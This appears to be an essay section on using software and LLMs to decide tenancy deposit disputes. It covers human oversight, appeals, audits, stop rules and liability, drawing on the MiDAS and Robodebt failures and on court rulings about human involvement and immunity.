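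In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and makes a broader case against relying on it. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that including a human makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and gives the agency and the supplier someone else to blame. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

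Frequent overrides by judges don't refute Green's argument, which depends only on people failing to improve the results. The Wisconsin judge went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, yet did no better with the recommendation than without it. The formula also sets a threshold for meeting Green's demand. Before the deposit scheme describes its reviewers as a safeguard, it should show that they correct more than 23% of the errors in its own drafts.

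### Relying on appeals instead

If the machine's decision takes effect unless a party appeals, 800 parties a year receive a wrong decision. Suppose 25% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed. The appeals correct 160 decisions and leave 640 wrong, which is 6.4% of all decisions.

That leaves out mistaken reversals. If 5% of the parties who rightly lost also appeal, there are 460 more cases to rehear. If the appeal adjudicators get 5% of those wrong, they add 23 errors and the error rate rises to about 6.6%, the same as when reviewers check every draft and correct 40% of the errors. At just over three hours each, the 660 appeals take about 2,100 hours a year, compared with 3,200 for the two reviewers.

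The average does not show who benefits. Suppose the 800 errors fall equally on landlords and tenants, but landlords' letting agents know the procedure and appeal in 40% of the cases they wrongly lose, while tenants appeal in 10%.

| | Wrong decisions against landlords | Wrong decisions against tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Before appeals | 400 | 400 |
| Parties who appeal | 160 | 40 |
| Decisions corrected | 128 | 32 |
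| Still wrong | 272 | 368 |

The machine was even-handed, but the final results favour landlords. A scheme that tests only the software would miss this.

Tenants who never saw the notice, can't read it or are too ill to deal with it won't appeal. Others may not appeal because they need a reference from the landlord, decide £200 isn't worth the trouble, or assume the computer must be right. Tenants who struggle with English could be at a double disadvantage if the machine wrongly rejects their claims more often and they appeal less.

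The rules for appeals can reduce the gap:

- A reply such as "I don't agree" should count as an appeal. The tenant can explain why later, with help.
- The deadline should start when the notice reaches her, and a person should be able to accept a late appeal for a good reason.
- The appeal should be free. A fee meant to discourage an agent who appeals every loss would also discourage a tenant with £200 at stake. The scheme could instead charge parties who repeatedly lose appeals.
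- The appeal adjudicator should decide the facts and the rule from the original evidence, before seeing the machine's decision.
- The scheme should keep the disputed money until the deadline has passed.

The scheme also has to decide whether a party can end up worse off by appealing. If the machine awarded a tenant £200 of the £400 she claimed, and a full rehearing might leave her with nothing, she may be afraid to appeal. The scheme can protect her by limiting the rehearing to the £200 she didn't get, unless the landlord appeals too. But if appealing carries no risk, more parties with weak cases will appeal, and the scheme will need more staff.

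Combining sign-off with appeals could correct some of the errors that reviewers miss, but a human signature may also stop people appealing. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Even minimal human review closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token check makes a flawed process look legitimate. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people saw joint decisions much as they saw human ones.

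Neither study measured appeals, but a hypothetical example shows the risk. If hasty reviewers correct only 20% of the errors, 824 decisions are wrong. If a reviewer's signature then lowers the share of wronged parties who appeal from 25% to 15%, about 725 decisions remain wrong after appeals, compared with 640 when there were no reviewers.

### What to make reviewers do

A reviewer who will read the evidence anyway should read it before the software's draft decision. In a deposit dispute, she could first record what damaged the carpet, which exhibit proves it, and roughly what the landlord should get. The software would then show her the draft, and she would have to explain any change of mind. This takes hardly longer than reading the draft first, and it protects her from anchoring on it. It also gives the scheme a record of her view before she saw the draft.

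A minimum time per file is easier to enforce but also easier to evade, because a reviewer can leave the file open while she does something else. It is more useful as a limit on how many drafts managers can assign. If each draft must get 45 minutes, they can't give two people 10,000 drafts a year.

To measure how well reviewers catch errors, the scheme plants drafts with known mistakes in their ordinary work and stops those drafts before they can take effect. If reviewers correct 40 of 100 planted errors, the true share of errors they correct is probably between 30% and 50%, which is above the 23% they need. The planted mistakes have to resemble the machine's real ones. A draft that omits the radiator tests whether reviewers opened the message, whereas a misspelled name tests only their proofreading.

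The people running the scheme should also measure how often reviewers wrongly change correct drafts, by adding drafts that a panel has confirmed as correct. If reviewers wrongly change 6 of 300 such drafts, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could be about 4%. At 4%, reviewers would have to correct 46% of the errors to offset the ones they introduce, so correcting 40% wouldn't be enough.

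In blind re-decision, a person decides a random sample of files without seeing the machine's result. If the scheme did this for 500 disputes a year, it would expect to find about 40 wrong decisions and could correct them. It could also estimate the machine's error rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. Unlike appeals, the sample includes people who never complain. The scheme could draw extra files from disputes in which one party never replied, as long as it left them out when calculating the overall error rate.

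The table uses the imagined scheme's figures and assumes that a full decision takes 3.2 hours.

| Design | Staff hours a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every draft in 19 minutes | 3,200 | Reviewers can't read the evidence and may add errors |
| A 45-minute minimum for every draft | 7,500 | Time spent doesn't prove attention |
| Evidence first, then the draft, in 45 minutes | 7,500 | Tired reviewers may enter a vague first view |
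| 400 test drafts, 100 of them with planted errors | 300, plus preparation | Covers only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant |
| Blind re-decision of 500 random files | 1,600 | Corrects only the decisions in the sample |
| Full rehearing of 660 appeals | 2,100 | Misses people who don't appeal |

For carpet disputes, limited staff are probably best used to rehear every appeal and re-decide 500 randomly chosen files. This takes 3,700 hours, only 500 more than the hurried sign-off. If a wrong decision would cause harm too serious to wait for an appeal, a person should decide every case, and reading the evidence before the draft is worth the extra time.

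### What courts have accepted as human involvement

Data protection law gives a scheme another reason to keep records of its reviewers' work, because a decision counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what meaningful involvement requires. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. Uber said employees on a specialist risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

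The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't properly established what the employees did in these cases or what qualifications they had, and the drivers had no real chance to give their side before losing their accounts.

A deposit scheme therefore needs more than a written procedure that promises human review. For each case, it should be able to show which exhibits the reviewer opened, what she concluded, whether she could overrule the draft, and how she took the parties' answers into account. Two reviewers with 19 minutes per file would struggle to produce such a record, but the appeal adjudicators could do so easily because they decide each case afresh.

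An American court took a very different approach in August 2026 because it faced a different question. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer who represented himself, had lost rulings in a Nevada family court. He sued the judge, Mari Parlade, in federal court, alleging that she had relied "wholly" on AI. He argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act, so judges' immunity from lawsuits did not apply.

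Absolute judicial immunity covers even mistaken or malicious acts, as Berman (2026) explains in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*. It fails only if the act isn't judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. To decide whether an act is judicial, the court asks whether judges normally do such things, whether the events took place in chambers, whether the dispute concerned a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with her in her official role. The judge's ruling in a pending case met this test regardless of how she had reached it, and the court dismissed the claim permanently.

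Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the allegation that the judge used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the Nevada federal court also didn't decide whether a judge may hand a ruling over to AI. It only had to decide whether the judge could be sued, and how she worked was irrelevant to that. The Amsterdam court, by contrast, had examined what Uber's employees really did because the drivers' rights depended on it.

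American courts generally give arbitrators similar immunity, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make judges or arbitrators read the file. A litigant who suspects that nobody read it has to challenge the ruling itself. In Los Angeles, she may have no reason to suspect this, because judges in the Learned Hand pilot don't have to disclose that they used the tool.

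## Detecting failure, repairing harm and stopping the system

A litigant who doesn't know that software decided her case is unlikely to report a fault in the software, so whoever runs it has to look for faults. Two governments did this far too late. Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud through its MiDAS system between 2013 and 2015, and Australia unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion through its Robodebt scheme between 2015 and 2019.

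Both were simple rule-based systems in which the government claimed the money and also decided whether the person owed it, so neither is a perfect guide to an LLM that decides between a landlord and a tenant.

### MiDAS: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling from 2020, describes how it handled suspected fraud:

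1. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If she didn't, the system found that she had deceived the agency on purpose. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not lied deliberately.
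3. The agency demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
4. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted her tax refunds. If that wasn't enough, the agency took money from her wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way of assessing. The questionnaire didn't warn claimants what would happen if they failed to reply. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013 and received her questionnaire in May 2014. She admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming anything. A year later, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a $28,380 penalty.

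The state's Auditor General reviewed about 22,000 MiDAS fraud decisions and found no fraud in 93% of them, according to Justia's summary of an appeal ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The Associated Press (2017) says the computer had decided these cases automatically.

Human involvement was only a limited safeguard. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of the 14,454 it had finished reviewing, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same decision rules as the software.

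In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $3,900 in five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $300 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the eight when she was on benefits. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't. A reversal therefore meant the agency couldn't prove fraud, and some of these people may still have received too much.

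### Who noticed, and why it continued

Signs of trouble appeared well before the agency acted. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, and judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that didn't involve fraud, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The backlog had started growing before MiDAS launched, so the software can't have caused all of it. But an agency that loses most of its appeals has reason to examine the decisions nobody appealed.

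A 2021 ruling in the Cahoo case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan helps explain why it didn't. A lawyer at the agency testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud and that nobody listened. The head of the collections unit had no part in deciding who owed money and no power to stop collection. When people phoned her unit to dispute a decision, staff told them to hang up and call another number. The bankruptcy unit sent files to the state's lawyers without checking whether the fraud findings were right.

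The agency's director received updates on MiDAS every week or two but testified that she was unaware of any "issues". She switched off automatic fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September, a federal official warned her that software was not allowed to make these decisions, and she replied that the rules contained no such limit.

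Repairing the harm took more than eight years. In 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit, agreeing to suspend collection under the automated system and review its fraud findings. That August, the Associated Press reported that the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 unappealed cases and reversed about 44,000 of them, and that it was refunding $20.8 million. The state later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identified.

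A separate class action, brought by Grant Bauserman and others, ended in a $20 million settlement. The Michigan Department of Attorney General expected payments in the first quarter of 2024 (*Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Just over 3,000 people share the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a notice from the claimants' lawyers, Pitt Law.

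### Robodebt: an average mistaken for a payslip

Australia reduces many social security benefits in any fortnight when the recipient earns money. The Robodebt scheme took annual income figures from the tax office, divided them evenly across the year, and compared the result with the income people had reported each fortnight. If someone couldn't explain the difference or didn't answer, the government told them they owed a debt.

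Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit, earning nothing. Robodebt would calculate:

(13 × A$1,500 + 13 × A$0) / 26 = A$19,500 / 26 = A$750

She truthfully reported no income while on benefit, but the software assumes that she earned A$750 in each of those fortnights. If the benefit were A$600 and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the software would think she was entitled to only A$300. It would claim the other A$300 back 13 times, giving her a false debt of A$3,900. (The benefit rules here are invented.)

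The annual total is correct, so checking it against the tax record wouldn't reveal the mistake. Averaging works only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and people who move on and off benefits often don't.

The government asserted unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and recovered roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The warnings were clearer than in Michigan. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department also said that changing policy in this way would require legislation. The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

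Ministers expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, which gave the government a strong reason not to look for errors. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it against other people. In the judge's view, it was clear by 2017 at the latest that the scheme was illegal, yet it ran until November 2019.

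The first class action settlement, approved in 2021, provided A$112 million in addition to refunds. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then reported in July 2023. It uncovered thousands of documents that supported a new allegation that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

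People can take A$1,750 without proving further loss, or apply for an individual assessment, if the government recovered money from them on a debt based wholly on averaging. The settlement also covers some people who suffered psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The final payments are due by July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

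### Lessons for a dispute between two private parties

The 93% figure isn't evidence of how often an LLM would make mistakes. An LLM that could read payslips wouldn't need to average an annual figure, and it could consider a claimant's explanation in her own words. But a scheme's designers could still withhold the payslips or instruct the LLM to treat silence as an admission. That risk isn't limited to governments, since the Dutch e-Court made mass default awards in private debt cases.

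The danger of collecting money before checking an objection also applies here. Bauserman protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund, three months before it declared its findings void. This is another reason for a deposit scheme to hold the disputed money until any appeal is over.

A private scheme doesn't keep the money it awards, so its reasons to ignore errors are less obvious. But it may depend on landlords for business, and when it makes a mistake, one party benefits and has no reason to complain.

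Faults may also be harder to find in an LLM. Once investigators knew about averaging, they could read the rule and look for every case where the software had applied it. If an LLM tends to overlook radiator leaks, there is no written rule to read, so the operator has to discover the pattern by comparing decisions.

### The same mistake 500 times

Suppose 500 of the imagined deposit scheme's 10,000 disputes each year involve a leak, and 20 human adjudicators decide 25 of them each. If each adjudicator has an independent 10% chance of misunderstanding the rule on leaks, and those who misunderstand it get every leak case wrong, then on average two adjudicators will be mistaken and 50 decisions a year will be wrong.

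If one machine decides all 500 and has the same 10% chance of getting the rule wrong, the expected number of wrong decisions is again 50. But there is a 90% chance that none are wrong for this reason and a 10% chance that all 500 are. The chance that all 20 people would independently make the same mistake is practically zero.

People's errors aren't completely independent, because people may have taken the same bad training course or used the same badly written manual. The Michigan staff who followed the agency's decision rules are an example.

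A single correction can fix a repeated fault everywhere, so the scheme gains a lot from finding such faults early.

### Measures that could have caught it

Few appeals may mean that people accept the decisions, or that they never saw them. About 70% of the unappealed cases that Michigan reviewed ended in a reversal. The next table shows how misleading the number of appeals could be in the deposit scheme. It uses the same assumptions about appeals as before, except for the changes shown.

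| | Normal year | Errors double | Errors double and notices go astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Share of wronged parties who appeal | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Total appeals | 660 | 820 | 580 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 28% | 42% | 26% |

If errors double, appeals rise by only a quarter, although their success rate rises noticeably. If notices also fail to arrive, both figures look better than in a normal year, so a manager who watched only appeals would think the machine had improved.

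A random audit avoids this problem. Blindly re-deciding 500 files a year covers about 42 a month, which should reveal three or four mistakes if the error rate is 8%. An alarm set at eight or more mistakes in a month would go off by chance in only about one month in 60. But if the true error rate doubled to 16%, the alarm would have only about a 36% chance of going off each month. It would take nearly three months on average, during which the machine would decide more than 2,300 disputes. The scheme should therefore audit many more files in the weeks after an update, when a new fault is most likely.

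The scheme should also compare results before and after each update. Suppose the share of disputes that tenants win falls from 50% to 44%. With about 830 disputes a month, chance alone would produce a change that large, in either direction, only about once in 70 comparisons. The cases may have changed, so the scheme should run the old version on the new files before blaming the update.

Outcomes for different groups need the same caution. If tenants who use an interpreter start losing more often, they may have weaker cases or the translation may be failing. Auditors have to read a sample of the files to find out.

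Defaults and abandoned cases can reveal problems that an audit of decisions misses. With MiDAS, someone should have asked why so many claimants didn't answer an accusation of fraud. In the deposit scheme, about 38 of the 192 tenants with new disputes each week don't reply. If that number jumped to 60, the likely cause would be a broken email system or a confusing new form, and staff could phone some of the tenants to check.

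### Deciding in advance when to stop

The scheme should fix its stop rules before launch, when nobody yet has a failing system to defend. After launch, a manager who has promised savings will find reasons to wait for more evidence before stopping the system. The thresholds below suit the imagined scheme's figures.

| Finding | What the scheme does at once |
|---|---|
| Eight wrong decisions in a month's audit of 42 files | People decide all new disputes until someone finds the cause |
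| The same fault in three files | People decide that type of dispute, and staff search for earlier cases |
| 60 tenants fail to reply in one week | No decisions against silent tenants until staff have checked the notices |
| More than 40% of a quarter's appeals succeed | The scheme doubles its random audit |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | The scheme returns to the tested version or stops |
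| A court or tribunal rejects a rule the software uses | The scheme stops applying the rule to anyone and holds the affected payments |

If Australia had followed the last rule, the first tribunal decision against averaging would have paused the scheme. An operator that believes the tribunal was wrong can appeal while people decide the affected cases.

Someone outside the team that runs the software should have the power to stop it, and that person's budget shouldn't depend on the money the software saves. The team shouldn't be able to restart it alone.

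The scheme also needs adjudicators on call who can take over from the machine. Without them, managers will hesitate to stop a faulty machine because they can't replace it. If the scheme moved all the staff who rehear appeals and audit files to new disputes, they could decide about 22 of the 192 that arrive each week. After six weeks, about 1,000 disputes would be waiting for a decision.

A stop rule has to cover payments and enforcement as well as new decisions, because old decisions can still take effect. Kristen Mendyk, another claimant in the Cahoo case, lost wages and tax refunds to collection until July 2016, almost a year after Michigan switched off automatic fraud decisions.

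### Reopening cases without waiting for complaints

Michigan Public (2016) reported in December that Congressman Sander Levin wanted the state to review every automatic fraud finding without waiting for people to ask. He was right, because people who hadn't known how to appeal were unlikely to know how to request a review. The agency's later review did reach people who had never complained.

Finding the people owed refunds was harder. By February 2019 the state was still looking for about 500 of them, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In Mendyk's case, the agency mailed its new decision in October 2016, and the post office returned it as undeliverable. A correction sent to the address that caused the original problem will often fail in the same way. The deposit scheme should try to reach people by phone,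 by email and through the bank account it last paid.

The second Robodebt settlement instead required people to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that they would lose their right to claim if they did not register by 6 March 2026, although the court later accepted those who registered by 15 May. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered, less than a third of the 433,000 against whom the government had asserted unlawful debts. Registration makes sense for losses that only the victim can prove, such as an illness, but less sense for the fixed A$1,750, since the government already knows whose money it took.

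To reopen its cases, the deposit scheme would first freeze any payments it still held. It would then run a corrected version of the software on all the old files, and people would re-decide the cases whose results changed, along with a random sample of the others. If the scheme knew only that the fault involved leaks, people could re-decide all 500 leak cases in about 1,600 hours.

The landlord may have spent the money by then. If 200 tenants each lost £200 because the software missed a leak, the scheme would need £40,000 to repay them. It should pay the tenants itself and try to recover the money from a landlord only if he gave misleading evidence, because an honest landlord was entitled to rely on a final decision.

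A scheme's rules have to provide a remedy for faulty awards from the start. An arbitrator's authority normally ends with the final award, apart from minor corrections, so a scheme that discovers a fault a year later may have no power to replace the award. It can still promise in its terms to compensate the loser without changing the award.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

In both failures, the public paid most of the cost. Michigan first argued that people harmed by MiDAS couldn't claim damages from the state for a breach of its constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), because no other adequate remedy existed. Bridget McCormack, who now runs the American Arbitration Association, was in the majority. One of the original claimants had already lost his case because he gave notice too late,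 so a right to damages doesn't help everyone.

Claims against individual officials are harder to win. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court in 2023 gave two of the agency's supervisors qualified immunity, which protects American officials unless they broke clearly established law. The court held that no earlier case had made clear that such notices and appeal procedures were inadequate for these claimants. It didn't decide whether the notices were lawful. Requiring clearly established law can favour officials who adopt new technology, because there may be no earlier case like theirs.

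Responsibility was also difficult to divide between the agency and its suppliers. FAST Enterprises built the software, but the agency supplied the decision rules. CSG Government Solutions, a consultant, had recommended spreading earnings over time when better information was missing and having a human examiner review the system's decisions. The agency didn't require that review. The district court found enough evidence that both companies had contributed to the harm to let the claims against them continue, and those claims were still pending in 2023.

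With an LLM, the supplier may bear more of the blame, because the operator can't read the faulty rule in advance. But the operator chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided how much to test it. A tenant who has lost £200 can't be expected to prove which of them caused the error, so the operator should pay her first and then recover what it can from the supplier. Its contract with the supplier shouldn't set a low cap on the supplier's liability, since one repeated fault could cost many times the monthly fee.

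Immunity may block a claim for damages in arbitration. In England, section 29 of the Arbitration Act 1996 protects arbitrators and their employees and agents unless they acted in bad faith, and section 74 protects institutions that appoint arbitrators from liability for the arbitrators' mistakes. In the United States, arbitrators' immunity generally extends to the organisations that administer their cases. If the AI Arbitrator misread the site manager's "go ahead" and the human arbitrator missed the mistake, the subcontractor probably could not recover its $40,000 from the arbitrator or the AAA. Judges have similar protection, even if they relied entirely on AI, as the Nevada case suggests.

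It is unclear whether arbitral immunity extends to a company that only supplies the software. Immunity exists mainly so that adjudicators can decide without fear that the loser will sue them, which is a poor reason to protect a developer from a claim about careless testing. A supplier might still argue that it acted as the arbitrator's agent, so the parties should settle the point in their contract.

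They could also agree that the result is a contractual decision rather than an award. English law doesn't give an expert who values a company the immunity it gives an arbitrator, so the loser could sue for negligence if the machine was wrong, unless the contract excluded liability. But the decision would be harder to enforce than an award.
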